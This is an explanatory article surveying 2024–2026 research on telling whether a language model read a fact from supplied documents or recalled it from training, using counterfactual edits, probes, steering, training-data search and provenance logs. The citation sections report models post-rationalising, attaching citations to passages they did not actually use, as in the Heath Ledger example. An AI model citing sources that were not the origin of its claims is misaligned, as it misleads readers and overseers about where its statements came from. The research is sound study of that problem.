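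Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, developed an efficient method of this type called ARC-JSD, which identifies the sentences an answer depends on by measuring how far the model's probabilities shift when each sentence is removed from the context. This helps find the relevant line in a long file, but separating reading from recall is a different task. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried removal methods on that task with six open models. Removing single passages gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and removing the whole context gave 0.62 to 0.75. They think this is because removing a passage weakens every candidate answer at once, so it never forces the model to choose between the context and its memory.

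Replacing the context with irrelevant text keeps its length and layout roughly the same. If the press office swaps the profile for an article about medieval poetry and the model still dates the prize to 2017, the year is almost certainly in the weights. If the year doesn't appear, the result is much weaker evidence, because unrelated text can suppress recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded an answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when given any context, relevant or not.

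### Altering the fact

Changing a fact in the context can show whether a model read its answer there or recalled it. Abbas and colleagues gave each model 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages apiece and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. They counted the new answer as read if it gave the false number and as recalled if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that contained neither number, and questions that themselves contained the original number.

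Abbas and colleagues gave one model passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, and it answered that Apple released the phone on "June 29, 1967", clearly taking the year from the passages. When passages put the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, the same model answered 1037, the true date, which must have come from its weights. Recall accounted for 1.2% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 13.3% from Qwen2.5-14B, which has about thirty times as many weights. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. Models with more than 14 billion weights might recall even more often, but the study did not test any.

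These percentages depend heavily on how the tester alters the passages. Abbas and colleagues first changed the text but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the year, and a model that read 2016 in the title was counted as recalling it. When they also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

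The size of the change matters as well:

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B: answers counted as recalled | Qwen2.5-14B: answers counted as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an impossible date is behaving sensibly, but its answer is weak evidence of where it would have got the date if the passage had been right. Abbas and colleagues concede that their test measures "resistance to contradicting evidence" more than where statements come from in general. The smallest change to the passage comes closest to the ordinary case, in which the document and the model's memory agree.

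Larger models can also detect the alteration. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date but flagged it as doubtful. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error in the supplied information. The test counts such answers as reading because they give the altered year, but human judges often called them recall.

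If an altered fact appears in the new draft, the model's output depends on the document for that fact. If the original fact persists, and no other supplied text contains it, the weights can override the document. Neither result fully explains where a fact came from in a run where the document and the weights agreed. A model can still read a fact from the document when it has that fact in its weights. Abbas and colleagues found 220 answers that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, and when the model was given an altered passage, it followed the passage in 191 of those cases.

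For Ruiz's prize, the press office could change the year in the profile from 2018 to 2015. New drafts that say 2015 would suggest that the model follows the profile and that the original 2017 was a slip. New drafts that say 2017 would suggest recall, since a slip in copying 2015 would be unlikely to produce 2017 again. For the bridge sentence, the office could replace "towers" with "pylons", which is equally true and so doesn't conflict with what the model has learned. If the new drafts use "pylons", the model is probably copying the wording.

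A tester who can see probabilities doesn't have to wait for the answer to flip. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 facts from a model's own training documents. For Einstein's birth year, the researchers supplied evidence for either 1879, which is right, or 1889, and measured

$$\log P(\text{original}) - \log P(\text{altered})$$

A positive value means that 1879 is still the model's more likely answer. If the value falls sharply when the evidence changes, the document strongly influences the answer, even if the value stays positive.

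Another approach is to rewrite a whole document around invented facts, so that the model has nothing relevant to recall. *MemoReason* (2026) compares real documents with fictitious versions. On questions whose answers changed with the rewriting, all nine models did worse on the fictitious version, six of them significantly so. Memory therefore probably helped with the real documents, though this comparison doesn't show that the models simply copied remembered answers. When the document lacked evidence for an answer, the models seemed slightly more likely to answer anyway if the subject was real, but the difference was not statistically significant.

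Generating every answer twice takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for a faster method. The best one compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and reached an average AUC of 0.79. Probabilities computed only with the passages were useless, because the model gave equally high probabilities to recalled facts and facts it had just read. Even the better signal mostly detects whether the model could already produce the fact without the passages. Among facts that Qwen2.5-7B could produce that way, the AUC fell to 0.65. If a system used the signal to flag recalled statements, more than half of its flags would be wrong on every model tested.

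### What tips the balance in a conflict

In 2023 Qinan Yu and colleagues gave small language models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether they answered London or Warsaw. The models were more likely to give the remembered capital when training texts often mention the country. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) on 31 models from four families, with 47,299 prompts about capitals and five other subjects, such as book authors and company founders.

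Larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often. The rank correlation between size and recall was 0.48 for capitals and 0.81 for book authors. A country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models, but no effect in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One explanation is that a model trained on enough text memorises even obscure capitals well.

The other results make it hard to call any model generally faithful to its documents. Changing only the wording of the question shifted a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points according to the study's abstract, and by up to 95 according to its detailed results. The larger figure comes from Qwen3-14B, which Fouilhé and colleagues prompted with either the question-and-answer form or an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim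 and the question raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 39 points. Further training after pre-training also had inconsistent effects. For capitals, it raised reliance on memory by an average of 41 points in the instruction-trained Ministral models and lowered it by 10 in Qwen3.

A model may also follow a false document because it doesn't know the right answer. The smaller models never named the right author of a book even when no false claim was present. Their low rate of recall when a document contradicts the right answer therefore reflects missing knowledge and isn't evidence of careful reading.

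Earlier studies differed widely on how readily models abandon what they learned in training. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed one about 96% of the time. Longpre's group had swapped a single name in each passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer. Xie's group had used fluent passages written to support the false answer. In a test that changes only a year in a document, the model may therefore reject the new year because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, rather than because it remembers the original.

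Jeripity Venkata divides conflicts into three "regimes". In the first, the model simply gets a document and a question. In the second, it has already given its own answer before a contradicting document arrives. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. The experiments used questions about facts such as who directed a film, 450 of them for the first two regimes and 100 for the third, each with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The table shows how often five models adopted it:

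| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. The subject's fame mattered mainly after a model had committed to an answer. In that condition, Llama accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the famous ones. DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its reliance on memory, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer. The high figures in the first column are also somewhat inflated, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly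 without any document, so in many cases they had no correct memory that conflicted with the document.

Whether a model follows a claim in a document can depend heavily on how the document presents it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B either a statement that the grass "is definitely purple" or an "unverified rumor" that it was, then asked for the colour. Across many such claims, the model followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. References to credible sources, evidence and consensus had a similar effect. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made almost no difference.

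Shih and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They averaged the difference in activity between confident and doubtful versions of true claims, and used the result as a direction representing authority. Next they took matched pairs of false claims, one confident and one doubtful, and swapped only the part of the activity along this direction. The swap reproduced 68% of the difference in behaviour in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

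If the profile says that Ruiz "reportedly" won her prize in 2018, a remembered 2017 is more likely to end up in the article than if the profile states the year flatly. If the press office told the system to use only the supplied files, the system is less likely to recall a contradicting year. How much less likely is uncertain, because answering one short question is a far easier test than writing a whole article from three files.

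### Training a probe to recognise the source

The small classifier that Brink and colleagues trained on internal activity is called a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. To train a probe to recognise recall, researchers need many hidden states for which they already know the source. The group built a collection of them, called AttriWiki, by leaving the model only one possible source each time:

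1. A program finds names of people, places and other things in passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini picks up to three per passage. It leaves out numbers and dates.
2. The model under study gets three differently worded prompts for each name, without the passage. If any of them brings out the name, the name counts as known.
3. GPT-4o mini deletes every mention of a known name from its passage, so the model can only recall it. It leaves an unknown name in place, so the model has to read it, and deletes some other name so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
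4. GPT-4o mini adds an unfinished sentence that asks for the name, and the model completes it.
5. The researchers record the hidden states at the first token the model generates and at the last token of the name.
6. The probe learns to predict from these states whether the model recalled the name or read it.

The main version of the probe uses two short equations:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(u^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

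The classifier combines the hidden states $h_\ell$ of all layers into one list of numbers, $\bar{h}$, using a learned weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer. It then multiplies each number by a learned coefficient from $u$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability of recall, $p$, with the function $\sigma$. Layers somewhat past the middle of the network received most of the weight.

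The best probes' score of 0.96 is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for reading and recall. A classifier given only the words of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68. So the two kinds of passage differ in wording, presumably because famous names appear in different sentences from obscure ones. But the wording explains only a small part of the probes' success. Without further training, the probes also scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on two standard question sets, one with supporting passages and one without.

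In training, the model already knew every name it recalled and none of the names it read, so the probe might have learned to recognise familiar facts instead of their source. Brink and colleagues checked this with questions the model could answer either from memory or from a supplied passage. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as read, whereas a detector of familiar facts would have classified them as recalled. When they paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% as recalled.

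The harder check used passages that contained the right answer word for word but in an unrelated setting. On these, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541. So the probe seems to react partly to whether the answer appears anywhere in the context. All the words of the bridge sentence are in the profile, so a probe would very likely classify it as read, and might do so even if the model had recalled it. The 87.1% figure has the same weakness. It can't count as accuracy because nobody knows how many of those answers the model took from the passage.

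Shih and colleagues caution more generally that information can be easy to find in a model's hidden states without having much effect on what the model writes. In an experiment with facts about countries and US states, a probe could distinguish confident from doubtful claims almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.995). But swapping the activity that the probe relied on, one layer at a time, changed the model's choice of source by less than 4 percentage points.

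### Comparing internal activity with and without the document

Yu, Xing and colleagues study the case in which the model's memory and the document agree. Their method runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. For each chosen layer, it reduces the difference to a single number. A classifier uses these numbers, roughly ten to twenty per model, to predict whether the document was in the training data.

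On nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the classifier had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for standard tests based on how well the model predicts the document. The internal signal was still present when Yu and colleagues matched the two groups of documents by topic, and it gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on a collection of book excerpts.

However, the classifier detects whether a document was in the training data, and a model can still take a statement from a supplied document that it saw in training. It can also recall something from a similar training text when the supplied document is new. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify the source of any single output. If the classifier flagged the newspaper profile as familiar, this would only confirm the press office's suspicion that the model could have recalled the bridge sentence.

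The main experiment also compares texts from different periods, and matching them by topic doesn't remove that difference. The familiar documents were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, and the supposedly unfamiliar ones were from after February 2018. The models are recent enough that many have probably trained on the later passages too, which would make the labels unreliable.

On another benchmark, MIMIR, the signal disappeared, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design, saying that its two groups come from different collections of text. This explanation is not very convincing, because a difference in origin would normally make the groups easier to separate. Dates may still have supplied much of the signal in the Wikipedia experiment, although the good results on books would then need another explanation.

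### Asking the model where its answer came from

Asking the model seems a natural way to find out whether it read a statement in the context or recalled it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the model's reply. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document stated the capital, the models answered "Paris" and reported the document as the source. When the document was a sentence about snow, they also answered "Paris" but reported their own knowledge as the source.

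Afendulev and colleagues tested whether a model checks the document again when it reports that a statement came from the document or from memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, called the key-value cache, and uses them to process later tokens. After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the stored results for the document with those of a different one. The model could quote the new document correctly, but its report about the source never changed.

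They then took two runs that both answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one without, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report changed every time to match the run the results came from, although the words and the document in front of the model stayed the same. So the report depends on a trace left while the model was answering, and isn't just a plausible story the model makes up afterwards from the text.

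That is encouraging, but the trace may record only that a supporting document was available. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish this from the model actually using the document. The model that reports the document as its source for "Paris" would have answered "Paris" without it, and the same doubt would apply to any report about the bridge sentence. The researchers also selected runs in which the report came out as expected, so their percentages don't measure how often such reports are right. The trace also exists only where the model has processed the original exchange, so a press officer who pastes the finished article into a new conversation and asks about its sources will get a guess.

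### Steering a model towards one source

The same internal signals can be used to change which source a model answers from. Afendulev and colleagues computed the average difference in stored results between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model was answering pushed it towards the document or towards memory, even against explicit instructions. In a model with 7 billion weights, this switched 71% of the answers from the document to memory and 85% in the other direction. In a model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 51% and 73%. Up to about 9% of the answers contained neither source's value.

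*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CK-PLUG, a method that adjusts the output probabilities instead. It compares how uncertain the model is about the next token with and without the retrieved text. If the text makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats this as a conflict and shifts the probabilities towards either the text or the model's memory, by an amount the user sets with a single parameter. When LLaMA3-8B was given false documents, its measured rate of memory recall was 42.1% without CK-PLUG, and changing the parameter could move it anywhere between 9.9% and 71.9%.

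Steering a model towards the documents helps a press office that trusts its files, but it also passes on any mistakes in them. If the newspaper got the year of Ruiz's prize wrong, a model that followed the documents perfectly would repeat the wrong year. Steering also affects only future drafts, and can't show whether the model read or recalled a sentence it has already written.

### Who can run these tests

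Probes and internal steering require access to a model's hidden states, so only the model's developer can use them unless the weights are public. A probe also works for only one model, so Brink and colleagues had to build a new data set and train a new classifier for each model they used. Methods based on probabilities need less access, but Abbas and colleagues point out that closed commercial models don't expose the probabilities their method requires.

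A customer of a commercial model can still change the documents and compare the resulting text. Jeripity Venkata's experiments did this with 9,970 requests to five models, which cost about $110. Ruiz's press office could afford to generate a few dozen drafts from an altered profile, provided it had kept the files and the exact instructions and the provider still offered the same model version.

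## What a citation or a matching source proves about origin

The press office can generate new drafts of the article about Ana Ruiz, but a reader of the published page usually has only its citations and a search engine. Suppose the sentence about the Ebro cites an encyclopedia entry that also gives the river's length as 930 kilometres. The entry gives the reader good reason to believe the sentence, but the citation is no evidence that the model got the length there. In this case, none of the model's documents mentioned the length, and a separate tool looked up the entry after the article was complete.

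### Support and origin

A source *supports* a statement if its content gives a reader good reason to accept the statement. Anyone who has both texts can check this by comparing them. A source is the *origin* of a statement if the model took the statement from it, either by reading it in the supplied context or by recalling it from training. Comparing the texts can't establish origin, because origin depends on how the model produced the statement.

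*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction for citations. It calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, an answer names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the fact from that document, or it may have produced it from training and then picked a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. The paper calls the second process post-rationalisation.

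Their definition requires support, so it leaves out sources that the model used but got wrong. For example, if the model miscopied the year of Ruiz's prize from the newspaper profile, the profile is the origin of a sentence that it contradicts. The encyclopedia entry on the Ebro supports a sentence but was not in the model's context, so support doesn't show that the model was given the source.

The sentence about cable-stayed bridges could have come from the profile or from an encyclopedia. Asking which one it depended on may not help. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a piece of supplied information as influential only if the model's answer changes without it. The profile would fail this test if the model could have written the sentence from its weights. If the same test were applied to training data, the encyclopedia would fail too, because the model could have used the profile instead.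 The test would then identify no source for the sentence, although both texts may have contributed to it.

### From a matching page to an origin

The inference from a cited page to an origin needs several premises:

1. The cited page contains the statement.
2. The page was available to the model when it wrote the sentence, either in the context or through training.
3. Nothing else available to the model, including a guess, would have led to the same sentence.
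4. Therefore the model took the statement from the page.

The sentence about Ruiz's medical leave came from the personnel note, even if the article doesn't cite it. The note was in the context and contains the details. The leave ended in September 2026, three months after the training cutoff, and no other supplied or fetched document mentions it. A guess is very unlikely to get both the length of the leave and the month of her return right.

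For the Ebro, only the first premise is established. The encyclopedia entry wasn't in the context, and an outsider can't tell whether it was in the training data. Even if it was, the length of a major river appears on many pages, and the model could have learned it from any of them. If the article cites the profile for the bridge sentence, the first two premises hold, but the third may not.

A citation could make the third premise unnecessary if it reliably recorded which page the model used. Its reliability depends on how the system produces citations.

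### Citations added after writing

Some systems write a draft and then attach citations, while others produce the citations along with the text. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, four of each kind, on four collections of questions, scientific sentences and factual claims. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 outputs for each combination of method and collection.

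The annotators found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when they were added during writing. In 37% and 41% of outputs respectively, they found citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the reference collection. The automatic scores showed more of a trade-off between correctness and coverage. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing during writing reached 94% correctness but covered only 27% of the reference sources, while citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and covered 74% of them.

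Adding citations afterwards therefore seems a reasonable way to give readers support, but none of these measures concerns origin. In the fact-checking test, the second-pass systems only had to find sources for existing claims, so even a perfect score would not show where the claims came from.

Wallat and colleagues call citations of this kind "unfaithful" by design, because the later search plays no part in writing the sentence. That is slightly too strong if the tool chooses only from pages the model had in its context. The tool may then cite the page the model used, but only because the texts match.

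### Citations written with the answer

A model that cites sources as it writes could in principle cite the passage it is using. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. They gave it real search questions with Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, added it to another passage, and ran the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if that passage was random, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

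Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They used about 500 questions from each of four collections. They took four consecutive words from the model's answer and added them to a passage the model hadn't cited for those words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

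The control measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the added words. For passages that the first answer hadn't cited, this rate is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original context and the model always picks its most probable token. The control matters more for passages the model had already cited for a different sentence. All of these were cited without the added words, so the 79% to 90% cited after the addition are not strong evidence of post-rationalisation.

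In the main test, which used previously uncited passages, the citation followed the added words for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three collections based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a collection of web text. The much higher figure for Command R+, a different model, came from a different prompt and was calculated only from answers that repeated the phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the Qwen model that other groups had trained to search for information by rewarding correct answers. Their rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it, and none was clearly better. The study would very probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The training probably didn't help because the rewards didn't depend on the citations. However, these models normally choose their own searches, and here they all had to work with the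 same five passages.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that a citation may also move because the model is following instructions, since the prompt tells it to use only the passages and the altered passage does contain the added words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits. Even if it always does, the new citation is poor evidence of origin, because the model wrote the claim before those words were in the passage.

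A citation that stays in place doesn't prove where the answer came from either, because a model could recall the answer from memory and keep citing the same best-matching passage. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

### Searching the training data for the same words

If the model recalled a statement, the statement came from somewhere in its training data. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that plant markers in the data before training from methods that infer sources from the finished output. Only the second kind can be used on a model trained without markers.

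*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a model's training data for the exact words of its output. It works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data. The 32-billion-weight model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Identical passages are therefore next to each other, so the system can look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each position in the output, it finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the collection. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of output, preferring long ones with uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Processing a 458-token answer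 takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk.

A match shows that the words occur in the training data, but it often doesn't show which document influenced the output. For example, when an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the search returned ten documents containing those words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or even as support for it, since a document can contain the words in a context that changes their meaning.

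The display can also overstate a match. OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches into one highlight, so the highlighted text may not appear as a whole anywhere in the data, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). If one document contained the first half of the bridge sentence and another contained the second half, and the two halves overlapped by a few words, OLMoTrace could highlight the whole sentence.

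Exact search has the opposite problem with reworded text, where it can fail to identify the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Short stretches still matched, but in longer ones the new names broke the text into fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer came first. On stretches of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of a method designed to tolerate such changes. The Ebro sentence could also be hard to trace, because its wording may be new even though the river's length appears widely in the training data.

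### Searching for similar passages

Similarity search can find reworded passages by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, used it to find outputs that resemble nothing in the training data. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data, and cut that data into pieces of up to 512 tokens. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest pieces and compared them with the output in more detail. The index and text they released take up about 20 terabytes.

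To give the similarity scores a reference point, the study ran the same search on human-written texts that weren't in the training data. It counted a model's output as novel if the output's best match was weaker than the human text's best match. Text that the models wrote without a substantial prompt was closer to the training data than the human text was, at every length from 50 to 500 tokens. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM's continuations were about as novel as the human ones. On a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, most models' correct answers were less similar to the training data than the reference answers were.

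If a search like this finds nothing similar, the model probably didn't copy the passage from a single document, but it may still have recalled a fact. A newly worded sentence about Ruiz's prize could count as novel even if the model took the year from the old web page. The shortest passages in the study were also 50 tokens long, much longer than the bridge sentence.

Researchers need to know in advance which document is right to measure how often a search finds it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, therefore used 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and other subjects. They trained nine open models further on the articles and altered versions of them, then asked them questions about the contents. For each answer, a search method ranked the documents, and it succeeded if a valid source was among the first ten.

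Some of the altered versions were deliberate traps. They kept the subject and much of the wording of an article but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. Li and colleagues compared eleven existing search methods with a ranking model that they trained to tell real sources from such lookalikes:

| Form of the question | Best existing method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
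| Content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or requiring several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

These results are probably better than an auditor would get on real data. The ranking model learned from answers whose sources were already known, and it could use the hidden states of the models under study. The collection was also tiny compared with a normal training set.

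Even with fabricated articles, the test can't establish which version of an article a model learned a fact from, because the models trained on both the article and paraphrases of it, and the test accepts any of these as correct. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence of support within the collection, not a definite claim about cause.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence methods do address cause. They estimate how an output would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular document. The direct test is to retrain the model once for each document, which is impossible for a collection of millions. The usual approximation needs only the finished model:

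$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $q$ is the output, $z$ is a training document and $L$ is the model's prediction error on a text. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how quickly that error changes with each weight. If the gradients for $z$ and $q$ point in similar directions, a training step on $z$ also tends to improve the prediction of $q$, and $z$ gets a high score. $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for a big model, and the methods differ mainly in how they simplify it.

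In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such a method to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training set of 365 million passages. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. They compared the method with BM25, a standard keyword search, on about 5,400 facts. Keyword search returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method.

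The order reversed when they measured the effect on the model. They gave it one extra training step on each retrieved passage and checked the probability of the correct answer. Passages chosen by influence raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those chosen by keywords. (This measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which isn't quite the same as the effect of never having seen it.)

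Some of the influential passages don't contain the fact at all. When the model answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues think such passages strengthen general associations, for example between names and nationalities. An answer based on these associations is closer to a guess than recall, and no single passage is its origin.

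Influence scores can also be inaccurate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, so they could confirm that a model had learned from those sentences before testing whether influence methods could find them. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the construction or fact. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens with language models. Actual retraining is also an imperfect standard, because its random elements can change the result.

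Facts that appear in many training documents are especially difficult to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. The attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. Adding documents that resembled the question without answering it reduced its success to almost zero.

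Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the standard measure of error. Its gradient for each token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. At $p = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01, so the tokens the model has learned best add little to the gradient. They removed this factor and used only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

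Even a better estimate can't identify a single origin if there isn't one. If 50 documents state the same fact, leaving out any one of them may hardly change the model, though leaving out all 50 would have kept it from learning the fact. The length of the Ebro probably appears in far more than 50 training documents, so there may be no single document the model got it from.

Developers can make tracing easier by tagging data before training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five datasets a tag and trained two 8-billion-weight models to add the right tag to an answer on request. The tags were correct about 96% of the time. A separate small model that classified the finished answers did slightly better, so the tags may partly reflect what answers from each dataset look like. Mo and colleagues reply that their tags remained accurate when the answers were single letters,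 while methods outside the model became unreliable. A tag identifies only the dataset, so it might show that the Ebro's length came from a collection of encyclopedia articles, but not which article.

### What a reader can establish when the training data is secret

These methods all need the training data or markers planted during training, and influence methods also need the model's weights. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that major developers keep the origins of their training data secret. So for most commercial models, a reader can show that a public source supports a statement, but not that the model used it.

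A page first published after the article can't be the source of a statement in it, and may have copied the statement from the article. The model also can't have memorised anything that became available only after its training cutoff. A page from before the cutoff may have been in the training data, but even a published list of that data that included the page wouldn't prove that the model learned the statement there.

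Long verbatim matches are stronger evidence. If a passage passes the matched comparison with unseen texts, its wording is very probably in the model's weights, but it could have come from any other copy of the page. A reader who finds the Ebro's length in an encyclopedia can report only that the encyclopedia agrees with the article.

### Records kept while the system writes

Ruiz's firm can do better because its system logs what it looks up. Hohensinner and colleagues quote a definition of data provenance as a record that "describes the origins and processing of data". For a model-written article, a useful record would include a copy of every document the system received or fetched, the time it arrived, and the exact passages placed in the context at each step, because a system may fetch a long page and give the model only an extract. The record should also include the instructions, the model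 version and every draft.

Such a record can show whether a page was in the context. If the model finished the Ebro sentence at 10:14 and the citation tool fetched the encyclopedia entry at 10:21, the model can't have read the length in that entry. If the record is complete and no earlier passage contains the length, the model must have recalled or guessed it. The saved copies remain useful if a website changes or disappears, and a tester can use them to repeat the run with a document removed.

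The record still can't show whether the model used a passage it had, so it doesn't settle where the bridge sentence came from. When the model recalls something, the system fetches nothing, so the record has no entry for it. For the prize, the record would rule out that the model read 2017 in a document, but it couldn't show whether the model recalled that year or miscopied another one.

The software around the model has to record the sources automatically, because a list written by the model may include pages that match the article but weren't used to write it.

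## Measuring accuracy when the model may already know the answer

A log of the documents the model had when it wrote about Ana Ruiz isn't enough to establish whether the article is right. The press office can check the article against its own files or against the facts, and the two checks may disagree. A model can also pass both checks without using the files if it has already memorised the answer.

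A statement is *faithful* if it agrees with the supplied context, and *factual* if it is true. The sentence about Ruiz's new job is both, because the press release announces the appointment and the firm did appoint her. The length given for the Ebro is factual, but none of the files mentions it. If the newspaper profile says that her bridge over the Ebro opened in 2024, but it opened in 2025, a sentence that repeats 2024 is faithful but not factual. If the prize's organisers confirm the profile's date of 2018, the article's date of 2017 is neither faithful nor factual.

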